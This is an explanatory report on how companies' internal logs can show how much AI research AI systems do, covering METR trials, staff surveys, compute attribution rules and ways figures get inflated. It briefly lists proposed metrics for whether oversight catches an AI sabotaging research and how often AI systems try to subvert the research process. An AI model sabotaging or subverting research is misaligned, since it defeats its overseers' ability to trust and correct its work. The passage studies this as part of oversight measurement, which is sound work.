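# Internal telemetry as evidence of research work done by AI systems

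## Internal records and what makes them hard evidence

Internal telemetry consists of the records that an organisation's computer systems produce during its work. At a company that develops AI models, it includes logs of training and testing jobs, counts of the text that the models read and write, and the history of every change to the company's code. Interest in these records has grown because AI developers now say that AI does a large part of their research and development, a practice usually called AI R&D automation.

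*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) collects several such statements. Alphabet told investors that AI generates half of the new code at Google. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that some of the strongest engineers he has met now hand almost all of their coding to AI. Outsiders have had little to check these statements against. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, got further than most. In November 2026 it found that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before, AP (2026) reported. Anthropic had given METR access to internal data, including training compute and the benchmark scores of internal models, according to a passage quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026). But according to a notice at the start of METR's public report, *Independent Assessment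 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

### The work and the traces it leaves

AI research is mostly a cycle of experiments, which Chan and colleagues break into four stages. Researchers come up with ideas and decide which to try. They design an experiment, which means writing and debugging code and assembling data. They run it, sometimes across many machines that need watching for signs of failure. Then they analyse the results, which suggest new ideas. AI can contribute to any stage, including the first. In one early experiment that Chan and colleagues cite, AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts.

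Researchers now do much of this work through agents, which are AI models that work through a task in many steps using tools such as a code editor or a job launcher. Suppose a researcher suspects that training a small model on more worked mathematics problems would improve its reasoning, and asks an agent to test this. The agent reads the existing code, writes a new version of the data pipeline, and launches twelve runs, each with a different share of mathematics in the training data. A run is one job that trains or tests a model. Two runs crash, and the agent restarts them. When all the runs finish, it plots the scores and writes a page of conclusions.

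Four systems will have kept traces of that afternoon.

- The *inference gateway* is the server that every request to a model passes through. (Inference is running a trained model to produce output, as opposed to training it.) Its log holds the account, the model, the time, and the number of tokens, the fragments of words in which models read and write.
- The *code repository* keeps each change to the code with its date and its nominal author.
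- The *job scheduler*, which assigns chips to runs, logs who submitted each job, how many chips it held, when it started and stopped, and whether it crashed.
- Chat channels and shared documents hold the request and the write-up.

Internal records cover some parts of the work better than others. The scheduler's log is exact to the second, but if the original idea came up over lunch, there is no record of it. The name fields can also be misleading. If the agent worked through the researcher's account, the scheduler lists all twelve runs under the researcher, and nothing in that log shows that an agent ran them.

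Agents also leave far more records of their work than people do. Chan and colleagues count this as an advantage for oversight, since an agent's logs and written reasoning make its work easier to audit than the same work by a human. But it makes comparisons over time harder. A person can think at a whiteboard for three hours without producing a log entry, while an agent doing the same thinking produces many thousands of tokens. When agents take over work from people, recorded activity goes up even if the amount of research stays the same.

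### Hard information, and three tests for it

Hard information is recorded in a form that someone other than its author can check and would read the same way, while soft information depends on the person who gives it. "This job held 64 chips for nine hours" is hard because anyone with the log can confirm it, and two readers will not disagree about what it means. "The agent saved me a week" is soft because it relies on the speaker's estimate of how long the work would have taken without the agent.

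A number can be soft evidence. The average of sixteen people's guesses, for example, is as soft as the guesses. Hardness also comes in degrees. Calling that nine-hour job "AI-run" makes the statement softer, because the label depends on a rule for what counts as the AI's work, and another company could reasonably choose a different rule.

The public hears a claim based on a figure, which is computed from a record of the work. For example, Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that in the second quarter of 2026 its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The work is whatever the engineers and Claude, Anthropic's model, did in those months. The record is the repository's history of merged code, meaning changes accepted into the shared codebase. The figure is the ratio of two daily rates, and the claim is that development has accelerated. Anthropic vouched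 for the record and the figure, but warned that lines of code measure quantity over quality and that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity.

Each step along the chain can fail in its own way, which gives three tests.

1. *Is the record complete and unaltered?* This concerns the step from work to record. A scheduler log fails if one research team uses a separate cluster that the log does not cover, or if someone has deleted the failed runs.
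2. *Does the figure track the work?* A perfectly honest log can yield a misleading figure. If a company tells its staff that it will count agent hours, staff can leave agents running overnight on nothing in particular. Every entry in the log is then true and the total means less than it did. This is gaming: changing a figure without a matching change in what it is meant to measure.
3. *What would faking it cost?* The people who publish the claim usually control everything behind it. Chan and colleagues list this among the limitations of their own proposals: companies would collect most of the data themselves, so outsiders would struggle to verify it, and a company that feared government intervention might understate how much it had automated. A company courting investors has the opposite temptation.

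The third test matters because when a false statement is as easy to make as a true one, a sceptical reader learns mainly what the company would like people to believe. Typing a larger number into a slide is easy, but making that number agree with the scheduler's log, the cloud provider's invoice and the electricity bill means altering several records kept by different people, some of them outside the company. A company could also game the records by running idle agents, but those agents would use chips that somebody wanted for other work.

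### How opinion fails

Records take more work to collect and check than researchers' own accounts of whether AI speeds them up. The best-known reason for distrusting those accounts is a randomised trial that METR ran with the AI tools of February to June 2025. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 programmers to work on large open-source projects to which they had contributed for five years on average. Each programmer listed real tasks from their own project and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI tools for that task. Because the tasks were set before the flip, nobody could make AI look productive by splitting one task into three. The programmers recorded their screens and reported the time they spent, and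 METR paid them $150 an hour.

The quantity of interest was the change in completion time:

$$S = \frac{\text{average time with AI allowed}}{\text{average time with AI disallowed}} - 1$$

A value of −50% would mean that AI halved the time. Becker and colleagues estimated S with a regression that adjusted for the forecast difficulty of each task. Over 246 tasks, the estimate was +19%, meaning the programmers were slower with AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and after doing the work they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Outside experts were further off, with machine learning specialists predicting a 38% cut and economists 39%.

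These programmers were decent judges of time in general. They could tell long tasks from short ones, as their forecasts correlated fairly well with how long the tasks took (0.64 with AI allowed, 0.59 without), and the trial relied on their own reports of hours worked. But they misjudged the difference AI had made, which is hard to perceive because nobody does the same task both with and without AI. Answering a question like "how much faster are you with AI?" requires that comparison.

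In the trial, programmers produced 47% more lines of code per forecast hour on the tasks where they could use AI, but the work took longer. An observer with access only to the repository would have seen the rise in output and missed the delay, which is a problem for anyone who wants to replace opinion with records. The repository's record would therefore have passed the first test but failed the second. Earlier studies had measured output by lines of code, commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests (changes proposed for review). Becker and colleagues object that AI can raise all of these without raising productivity, by making code wordier or by breaking work into smaller pieces.

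METR measured the slowdown in experts using early-2025 tools on huge codebases they knew well, and it cautioned against generalizing further. The slowdown is very weak evidence about the agents of late 2026. The gap between how fast the developers thought they worked and their measured speed is the more durable result, though it too comes from only 16 people.

In August 2025, METR began repeating the trial to update its results, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones working on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated a change in completion time of −18% for the returning group and −4% for the newcomers. Both confidence intervals include zero (−38% to +9%, and −15% to +9%), and METR calls the data an unreliable signal. Some programmers refused to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Of those who did take part, 30% to 50% said they had held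 back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One participant finished none of the tasks assigned to the no-AI group. Others ran agents in the background while working on something else, so their hours could not be matched to individual tasks. Cutting pay to $50 an hour probably made the selection worse. Since AI was likely to help most with the missing people and tasks, METR thinks the true speedup is probably larger than its estimates, and that programmers gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier.

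Trials of this kind need people who will work without AI, and such people are getting scarce. Logs accumulate whether or not anyone volunteers, which is one reason METR named observational data among the alternatives it wanted to pursue. But logs can establish only what happened, not what would have happened without AI, because they don't provide the missing comparison group.

Surveys have grown larger and more careful. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers about their gains from AI. It distinguished speed (how much longer the same tasks would take without AI) from value (how much more worthwhile work gets done), which people often conflate. The median answer was 3x for speed and 1.4x to 2x for value, depending on the wording. A researcher who builds an interactive dashboard in an hour instead of a week has gained a lot of speed, but perhaps hardly any value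 if the project did not need a dashboard. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains in value of any group. METR tentatively suggests that they lowered their estimates because they knew about the earlier trial. Seven respondents gave answers of 10x or more on at least two of the value questions. METR was able to look at public work by two of them and is confident that both overstated their gains.

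METR still thinks surveys are useful because they are cheap, reach many people, and can collect information that no log contains. But respondents' answers changed with the wording of the question and apparently with what they had read beforehand, as one would expect of soft information.

### A staff survey as safety evidence

The errors described so far all make AI look better than it is. A survey inside Anthropic shows how opinion can lean the other way when the question is about danger. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Most of the company's automated tests of autonomy had become too easy to be informative, so the argument rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR reviewed it that spring and had access to the questionnaire.

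The crucial survey question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, with modest improvements to its tools. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* points out that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". A respondent who put the chance at 0.1% would have chosen the same answer as one who put it at 45%, so even a unanimous result could not have shown that the risk was very low.

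The survey's framing also leaned in one direction. Its title named ASL-4, one of Anthropic's safety levels, and its opening told staff that their answers were a main input to ruling that level in or out. The key question appeared in a table about capabilities "that we don't expect to see" in the next three months. Five of the sixteen participants still gave an answer other than the lowest. Anthropic followed up by direct message with only those five, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in summaries of the exchanges, but noted that people may find it harder to give an alarming answer in a conversation than on a form.

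One of the five never directly answered the question. In its summary of the original review, METR says Anthropic counted this missing response as a negative one. An accurate report would have given fifteen answers below 50% after follow-up and one missing response. METR expected Anthropic to correct the text and wrote a second version of its review on that assumption.

METR still agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of outside evidence, namely its own tests of the model and several months of public use without credible reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any important field of research. METR would probably have disagreed if it had only had the survey.

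The survey does badly on all three tests. Its record was incomplete, its answer scale could not separate negligible risk from substantial risk, and simply changing the wording might have changed the result. None of this requires bad faith. Because self-reports were too high in the trial and may have been too low here, a reader cannot correct them by subtracting a fixed percentage.

The problem continued after that report, when an Anthropic staff survey gave a fourfold productivity gain from the company's next major model, Claude Mythos. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputed the figure and asked the company to define precisely what it believed had quadrupled and, ideally, to let a third party conduct the survey. METR's review had also asked for better surveys (more respondents, neutral wording, an option for a chance below 1%). It also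 suggested other kinds of evidence, such as tracking how much the company spends on different research inputs.

### Inputs, activity and outputs

Records can describe the inputs, activity or outputs of research. *Inputs* are what the company puts into research, such as chips, money and salaries. *Activity* is the work itself, such as runs launched and hours that agents spend working. *Outputs* are the lasting results, such as merged code, finished analyses and, eventually, better models.

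Inputs are comparatively hard to fake, because somebody outside the company often sold them and has an invoice. But they are the weakest evidence of results, since a company can use any amount of computing power on bad ideas. Outputs are closer to what people care about, but counting them takes judgement about what is worth counting, as the 47% more lines of code in METR's trial showed. Activity figures have some of both weaknesses, because they are easy to inflate and a run from which the researchers learn nothing counts the same as one that changes the plan.

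In March 2026, Chan and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation GovAI, published the first systematic list of ways to measure AI R&D automation. Its fourteen metrics fall into four groups. Five are experimental: AI performance on research tasks, how that performance compares with humans and human-AI teams, tests of whether oversight would catch a sabotaging AI, tests for misaligned behaviour, and yearly gains in computing efficiency. Two come from surveys, one on productivity and one on AI's role in high-stakes decisions. Three are operational, drawn from work as it happens: how researchers divide their time, how many defects turn up in AI outputs, and how often AI systems try to subvert the research process. Four are organisational: researcher headcount and performance, how computing power is divided among activities, computing's share of research spending, and lists of what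 AI systems may do without human approval.

The scheme covers more than AI R&D automation, because Chan and colleagues also want to know whether safety research keeps pace and whether people can still oversee the work. For every metric, they discuss feasibility, limitations and how sensitive the information is. They do not think any single metric is enough. For example, computing's share of total research spending should rise as AI takes over work from salaried people, but it will also rise if chips become more expensive or if the company decides to train a bigger model.

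Four records bear most directly on the claim that AI systems do the research, and they fit into this scheme only in part.

| Record | System that keeps it | Kind | Nearest metric in Chan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used by experiments that AI systems run | Job scheduler | Input | Distribution of computing power |
| Agent usage: tokens, running time, cost | Inference gateway | Input and activity | Internal inference, one category of the same metric |
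| Number of experiments | Job scheduler | Activity | None |
| Authorship of merged code | Code repository | Output | Defects in AI-made outputs, which requires tracking what AI wrote |

The last column has gaps because Chan and colleagues ask mostly what AI does to an organisation, so they sort computing power by purpose (training, evaluation, experiments and so on). Sorting by purpose doesn't show whether a person or an agent launched a given experiment. Determining that requires an attribution rule, which decides whether a run, a line of code or a task counts as the AI's work. All four records need such a rule before anyone can turn them into a figure about automation, and none of the systems that keep them supplies one.

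Some developers also use their logs to rate how much of their work AI does. A person or a model reads the records of completed tasks and places each task on a scale from no AI involvement to no human in the loop. These ratings measure AI's contribution more directly than counts of chips or tokens do, but they are softer evidence than the logs because they depend on the rater's judgment.

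## Computing power used by experiments that AI systems run

Experiments need chips, which are scarce and expensive, so AI developers log who uses them to allocate them and control costs. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute (computing power) and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, as Josh You reports in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*. It spent $433 million in all of 2023. If developers' logs also recorded whether a person or an AI system ran each experiment, they would show how much of the experimental compute went to AI-run work.

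### How a developer accounts for its compute

Each entry in the job scheduler's log gives the job's owner, chip count, times and chip type, and usually a project label that the owner chose. Multiplying the number of chips by the hours the job held them gives its size in GPU-hours. GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the most common chips for AI work. A job that holds 64 chips for nine hours uses 576 GPU-hours.

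In the earlier example, a researcher asked an agent to test the effect of more mathematics data. If each of the twelve runs held 8 chips for five hours, together they used 480 GPU-hours. The two runs that crashed had each held their chips for two hours before the agent restarted them, which adds 32. The account includes these failed hours because they also used chip time, so it shows a total of 512 GPU-hours, about 6% of which produced nothing.

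Dean and Larsen describe a fuller log in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), which proposes that companies publish how they divide their compute so that outsiders could verify a slowdown in AI development. The entry for a research job would also list the code and datasets the job used, with pointers to the agent that started it and to any agents or jobs it started. Following those pointers backwards would lead from the twelve runs to the agent, even if the agent had worked through the researcher's account.

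Developers own several generations of chips, which do different amounts of computation in an hour. Dean and Larsen therefore convert all chip hours to a common unit, such as hours on Nvidia's H100. The conversion can change the AI share considerably. Suppose people's experiments take 1,000 hours on a new chip, while agents' experiments take 1,000 hours on an older chip that runs at 40% of its speed. By raw hours, agents used half of the compute. In hours on the new chip, they used 400 out of 1,400, or 29%. No conversion is exactly right, since one chip may be twice as fast as another at arithmetic but no faster at moving data. Dean and Larsen ask companies to publish the ratios they use.

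The developer then sorts the totals by purpose, typically into categories like these:

- *Pre-training*, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.
- *Post-training*, the later training that makes the model useful and shapes its behaviour.
- *Experiments*, which test ideas, mostly on smaller models that the company will never release.
- *Evaluation*, which measures what a model can do.
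- *Internal inference*, in which the company's own staff and agents use its models.
- *Customer service*, in which the company runs models for its users.

The boundaries between these categories are partly a matter of judgment. During reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), a model makes many attempts at practice problems. Dean and Larsen count the compute for those attempts as internal inference, along with evaluations and coding agents. Someone else could reasonably count it as post-training, or as experiments if the training was a test of an idea. Dean and Larsen also have a separate category for idle chips, which covers spares, downtime and racks not yet switched on.

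With the experiments set apart, the AI-run share of experimental compute is

$$\text{AI-run share} = \frac{\sum_{j \in E} a_j\, w_j\, n_j\, t_j}{\sum_{j \in E} w_j\, n_j\, t_j}$$

where *E* is the set of experiment jobs, *n* is the number of chips that job *j* held, *t* is the number of hours it held them, and *w* is the conversion ratio for that type of chip. The remaining term, *a*, is 1 if the attribution rule gives the job to the AI and 0 if it does not. The scheduler records *n* and *t* exactly. The company chooses *w* by convention. Only *a* has anything to do with automation, and the company has to supply it from outside the basic log.

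### How much compute goes to experiments

The AI-run share would matter little if experiments used only a small part of a developer's compute. Outsiders can get some idea of how much experiments use by subtracting the cost of final training runs, which produce the released models, from total spending on compute for research and development. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, compares the two figures for three companies, using estimates of what their final runs cost.

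| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share on final training runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

The totals for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, come from the documents they filed before listing on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. Epoch AI had to estimate the cost of the final runs from the number of calculations that each model's training took:

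$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{calculations}}{\text{chip's peak speed} \times \text{utilisation}} \times \text{price of chip time}$$

Utilisation is the fraction of their peak speed that chips reach in practice. For example, training a model that needs 10²⁴ calculations takes about 1.1 million GPU-hours on chips with a peak of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ calculations per second and a utilisation of 25%. At $2 per GPU-hour, that costs about $2.2 million. Epoch AI put utilisation for ordinary training between 15% and 35%, and the price between $1.50 and $3.00 per GPU-hour. The cost of the same model differs almost fivefold between the cheapest and most expensive combinations of these values.

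A single model can also change the result. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 accounts for about 40% of the company's estimated training cost, but Epoch AI's estimate for that model ranges from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo family, the share of MiniMax's spending that went to final runs falls from 22.6% to 12.2%, close to the share at the other two companies. In every case, final runs still account for well under half of the spending.

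The other 77% to 90% is an upper limit for experiments, because it includes generating synthetic training data and training models that the companies never released. It is also a share of spending. Experiments get less calculation out of each paid hour than final runs do, because chips wait between runs, jobs fail and people stop to debug, so their share of calculations performed would be smaller than their share of GPU-hours. The figures are from 2024 and 2025, before agents were doing much of this work. They make it likely that experiments were a major use of research compute, but they don't show who ran those experiments.

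### What makes a run the AI's

Take an invented company that uses 10,000 GPU-hours on experiments in a month. Its logs and documents allow it to divide them as follows.

| Who designed the run | Who launched it | Did a person approve it? | GPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | Not needed | 1,000 |
| People | Agents | Yes, by ordering it | 6,000 |
| Agents | Agents | Yes | 2,500 |
| Agents | Agents | No | 500 |

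The AI's share of the 10,000 GPU-hours depends on which runs are counted as its own. If it only has to launch the run, the share is 9,000 GPU-hours, or 90%. If it must have designed the run, the share is 30%, and if it must also have acted without anyone's approval, the share is 5%. All three figures are accurate and come from the same month's logs, so the company could give investors the 90% figure and a worried regulator the 5% figure.

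Fixing one rule and watching the trend helps less than it might seem. Suppose the company again uses 10,000 GPU-hours a month a year later. Experiments designed by people now use only 4,000 of those hours, including 200 for experiments that people also launch themselves. Experiments that agents design with approval use 5,500 hours, and those they design without approval still use only 500.

| A run is the AI's if an agent ... | First month | A year later |
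|---|---|---|
| launched it | 90% | 98% |
| designed it | 30% | 60% |
| designed it and launched it without approval | 5% | 5% |

The same company's year therefore looks like a modest rise, a doubling or no change, depending on the rule. Nearly everything already counts under the launching rule, so that figure can't rise much further. It measures the part of the work that is easiest to hand over, and would have risen fast as soon as agents could use the job launcher. The figure under the approval rule mostly reflects the company's policy on what agents may do alone. It could stay the same even if an agent became a far better researcher, because the company might still want a person to sign off.

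Designing an experiment is closest to what people usually mean when they say that AI does research, but it is also the hardest of these activities to identify from a log. A scheduler with Dean and Larsen's pointers can identify the launcher automatically, but to find the designer, somebody has to read the request, the agent's transcript and perhaps any earlier discussion. In the mathematics example, the researcher had the idea that more worked problems would help, while the agent wrote the data pipeline and may have chosen the twelve proportions to try. All 512 GPU-hours would be credited to the researcher under a rule based on who had the idea, but to the agent under a rule based on who settled the details of the experiment.

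A permissions system clearly records that someone approved a run, but the record shows little about how much that person contributed. Someone who approves forty runs with one click leaves the same record as someone who spends an hour checking every one.

Researchers automated experiments before they had AI agents. A short script can launch two hundred runs, one for each combination of settings, and some search programs choose the next setting from the results so far. Neither needs a language model. If the rule counted every run that no person launched by hand, the company would credit these runs to AI and wrongly conclude that AI had been running its experiments for many years.

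The launching rule thus gives a fairly reliable figure for something of limited interest. People care more about what the designing rule measures, though that figure is less certain. A developer could publish the GPU-hours in all four rows of the first table, so that readers could apply whichever rule fits their question.

The percentage also depends on which total is used as the base. If the invented company uses 10,000 GPU-hours on experiments, 40,000 on all research and development, and 100,000 altogether, then the 3,000 GPU-hours used by experiments that agents designed are 30% of experimental compute, 7.5% of research and development compute, and 3% of all compute.

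### What companies have proposed and published

Chan and colleagues rate the distribution of compute by purpose as relatively straightforward for companies to track, and expect that recording how researchers spend their time would take somewhat more effort. They also consider compute distribution a promising candidate for confidential reports to governments, perhaps with only industry-wide totals made public. Third parties could try to estimate it from public sources, as Epoch AI has done. Also breaking compute down by who designed each run would probably be less straightforward, because it would take much of the reading and judgement described above.

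*Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., April 2026) is a guide that sets out what developers should report about the models they use in-house. It lists measures of a model's actual contribution to research and development among the signs that the model might have the means to do harm on its own. One such measure is how much compute goes to experiments that humans designed and coded, and how much goes to experiments that AI designed and coded.

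This version of the designing rule adds coding, so a run belongs in neither class when a person decides what to test and an agent writes all the code. In the invented company, such runs could be most of the 6,000 GPU-hours in the second row. A report with only two classes would have to assign those hours to one or the other, and the AI share would come out anywhere from 30% to 90% depending on the choice. A third class for mixed runs would avoid this problem.

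Delaney and colleagues wrote their guide to fit existing law. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both call for reports on the risks of internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. The European Union's Code of Practice asks its signatories to describe how they have used a model, including to develop other models. But the state laws in particular give developers much freedom over what to report, and Delaney and colleagues say their recommendations go beyond the legal minimum in several respects.

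In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* presented three measurements that could help the public follow AI development: how much of the research AI performs, how well people oversee agents, and how compute is allocated. Anthropic reported that about 6% of its R&D compute went to safety research, compared with about 12% of the compute used in AI-driven R&D.

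The figures cover one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report. That is a short period for this kind of measurement, because a large training run can occupy many of a developer's chips for weeks, reducing the share used by other work even if nobody has cut back on it. IT之家 reports that Anthropic warned that safety research often needs far less compute than training a frontier model, so its share of compute is a poor guide to the overall effort. A safety team might spend a month reading transcripts and use very little compute. Anthropic also expects the numbers to change if developers coordinate to slow down, as Amodei has called for.

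Neither percentage is the AI-run share. Both describe what the compute was for, and a reader who saw "12%" next to "AI-driven" could easily take it for the portion of research that AI drives. The pair does allow one inference. Assume that the AI-driven work is part of the same pool of R&D compute, and call its share of that pool *x*. Safety research inside the AI-driven part then uses 0.12*x* of the pool, which cannot exceed the 0.06 that goes to safety research altogether:

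$$0.12\,x \le 0.06 \quad\Rightarrow\quad x \le 0.5$$

On that assumption, AI-driven work used no more than about half of Anthropic's R&D compute that week, and possibly far less. The assumption also implies that AI drove about twice as large a share of safety compute as of R&D compute overall. Both results depend on how Anthropic decided which work was AI-driven and which was about safety.

Anthropic did that classification itself. It plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its internal risk assessment teams and have them monitor measurements such as these. To check a split of computing power properly, the evaluators would need the job records and the classification rules as well as the final percentages.

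### How to move the share without changing the research

Someone can change the AI-run share by relabeling runs, without altering any start time or chip count. Suppose the invented company relabels 4,000 GPU-hours of human-designed experiments as "post-training", on the grounds that they concerned the next model's post-training. The share designed by AI systems rises from 30% (3,000 out of 10,000) to 50% (3,000 out of 6,000), even though nobody has run anything new and each label is defensible on its own. Moving agents' runs out of the experiments category would lower the share.

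Misclassification is one of the weaknesses that worry Dean and Larsen most, partly because it can happen without deliberate deceit. Staff who know which label their managers would prefer may choose it in close cases. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies publish short descriptions of a random sample of, for example, thirty projects they have classed as not advancing AI capabilities, with larger projects more likely to be chosen. Such a sample would catch large errors more reliably than small ones. If one mislabelled project makes up 10% of the compute in that class, thirty independent draws miss it only about 4% of the time, but if it makes up 1%, they miss it 74% of the time. Even when the project is drawn, readers can detect the error only if the description reveals it.

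Changing who submits the jobs is just as easy. A researcher who has already chosen the settings and written the code can tell an agent to submit the job, and the run then counts as the AI's under the launching rule. The invented company could raise its launching share from 90% to 100% by making this the standard way to submit jobs. If agents instead submit their jobs under researchers' names and the log has no pointers, the launching share falls towards zero. Neither practice changes the share under the designing rule, but a company could inflate that share by having an agent write up a proposal for an experiment that a person had already decided on.

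Under the approval rule, by contrast, the company can lower the 5% by adding a button that someone presses without looking, but can raise it only by letting agents run more experiments without permission. That would be a real change in how it oversees them, and it would be dangerous to make that change just to improve a statistic.

Filler runs cost more. The company could have agents design and launch experiments that nobody needs. To raise the AI share from *p* to *q* in this way, it must add

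$$\frac{q-p}{1-q}$$

times its present experimental compute. Going from 30% to 50% takes another 40%, or 4,000 GPU-hours in the example. At Epoch AI's range of prices that costs between $6,000 and $12,000. A developer that spends a billion dollars on experiments would have to add $400 million. The price rises steeply near the top, so that going from 90% to 95% means doubling the total. Routing would therefore be the natural way to inflate the launching share, and relabelling the natural way to inflate the designing share.

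Idle chips weaken this protection. In Dean and Larsen's invented example of a disclosure, 7% of all compute is idle. A company that has already paid for those chips can fill them with agents' runs for little more than the cost of electricity. It might do so without any dishonest intent. When chips are idle overnight, letting an agent try a few unpromising ideas is sensible, but it raises the AI share by more than it advances the research. It would help to see the idle figure next to the experiments figure, since a sudden fall in idle compute as experiments rise would need explaining.

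The company's scheduler also doesn't record experiments that a team runs on chips rented elsewhere, or that a partner runs on the company's behalf, although the supplier's invoice might. Dean and Larsen recommend that companies state in their disclosures that they are not using outside compute in this way.

Mixed-purpose work, such as a new training method that might make a model both safer and more capable, is harder to classify because there may be no correct answer. Dean and Larsen class compute as capabilities work if it has any positive effect on capabilities, even if it also helps with safety. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, also favor counting too much over counting too little. They want to limit the compute that goes into making AI more capable, and they consider it much worse to let real capabilities work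 escape the limit than to count some harmless work. They want a definition that still holds when companies reframe their activities to avoid it, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would meet these conditions, but they accept a more complicated definition, mainly so that companies can still use compute for safety research and for giving outsiders access to models.

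The choice could easily double a figure as small as Anthropic's 6%. If 6% of a developer's R&D compute went purely to safety and another 6% served both purposes, Dean and Larsen's rule would give a safety share of 6%, while a company that counted every run with some safety benefit would report 12%.

Runs that a person and an agent designed together raise the same difficulty for the AI-run share. Suppose that in 2,000 of the 6,000 GPU-hours in the second row, the person chose the question and the agent chose the settings. The designing share is then 30% if those runs count as human, 50% if they count as the AI's, and 40% if each side gets half. Westover and Sheffield's approach of deciding beforehand which mistake is worse would help here too, but which one is worse depends on the reader. A regulator concerned about unsupervised research would want doubtful runs counted as the AI's, while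 an investor wary of hype would want them counted as human. A developer that wants to convince a sceptic should count doubtful runs against its own claim.

The share can also mislead when everyone is honest. An agent's time costs much less than a researcher's, so an agent may try fifty settings where a person would have thought for a while and tried five, which by itself raises the AI share. The share can also fall because agents become more efficient. If the invented company's agents learned to get the same findings from half the compute, their 3,000 GPU-hours would shrink to 1,500, and the designing share would drop from 30% to about 18%. Readers could then conclude that the agents were doing less of the research, when they had become better at it.

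An agent might spend a day reading old results and reasoning about them, then launch one small run that answers the question. Almost all of the compute behind that result is internal inference, so very little of it counts as experiment compute.

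## Agent usage measured in tokens, running time and cost

An agent's reading and reasoning show up mainly in the inference gateway's log, because every step is a request to a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic published figures on how much their staff use agents, but in different units. The same day's work can look large or small depending on the unit and the counting rule.

### One line per request

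A gateway usually logs one line per request, recording how long the reply took and separate counts of input and output tokens.

An agent sends a model many requests in the course of a task. Each request contains the history of the task so far, and the model replies with an action, such as running a test. A program carries out the action and adds the result to the history. The model therefore rereads the start of the history at every step. To save work, the servers cache text that the model has just read, which means they keep a processed copy of it. Caching makes rereading much cheaper, so gateways count cached tokens separately.

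Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions and code, and each step adds 2,000 tokens to the history, of which the model writes 500. Over 100 steps, the model reads

$$\sum_{k=0}^{99} (20{,}000 + 2{,}000\,k) = 11.9 \text{ million tokens}$$

and writes 50,000. About 98% of the reading is rereading. A company could truthfully report either 12 million tokens or 50,000 for this task, depending on whether it counts everything or only output.

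The total also depends heavily on how many steps the agent takes. If it finished the same task in 40 steps, the model would read 2.4 million tokens, about a fifth as many.

### Four figures from the log

The simplest figure is a count of tokens. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, counted output tokens at OpenAI, where several of them work. The median researcher there generated more than 50 times as many in June 2026 as in November 2025, doubling roughly every five weeks. For the median employee in a legal role, the number grew 13-fold. Part of this growth came from a switch to Codex, OpenAI's agent platform, which had largely replaced ChatGPT for work inside the company. An agent can write thousands of tokens on a request that a chatbot would answer in a few hundred.

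The second figure is what the tokens would have cost a customer:

$$V = p_{\text{new}}\,x + p_{\text{cached}}\,c + p_{\text{out}}\,y$$

Here *x* is the number of tokens the model read for the first time, *c* the number it reread from the cache, and *y* the number it wrote. Each *p* is the public price per token. *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) lists the prices of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at its announcement in June: $5 per million new tokens, $0.50 per million cached tokens and $30 per million output tokens. At those prices, the 100-step task costs $8.43. An analyst who priced the cached tokens as new would get $61.

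Running time is the third figure. Developers express it in agent-workdays, each of which is eight hours of one agent's running time, and compare it with the work of people:

$$\text{agent-workdays per human workday} = \frac{\tfrac{1}{8}\sum_i h_i}{D}$$

where $h_i$ is the number of hours that agent *i* ran and *D* is the number of days that people worked. The gateway's log alone isn't enough to calculate this. If an agent launches a three-hour training run and waits for the result, no requests arrive for three hours, just as if the agent had finished. The developer needs another log of when each session opened and closed, or a rule such as ending a session after thirty minutes without a request.

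The choice of rule for counting running time can change the result tenfold. A researcher might keep four agent sessions open for ten hours each. In each session, the model generates replies for one hour, the agent's tools run tests for another, and the agent waits the other eight hours for the researcher to answer a question or give it a task.

| An agent is running when ... | Hours per session | Agent-workdays, all four sessions |
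|---|---|---|
| the model is producing a reply | 1 | 0.5 |
| the model or a tool is working | 2 | 1 |
| the session is open | 10 | 5 |

The last figure is the number of agents active at once, either at a given moment or at the day's peak. It needs the same rule about waiting and one for counting subagents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. If an agent hands a job to four subagents and waits for them, the count could be one, four or five.

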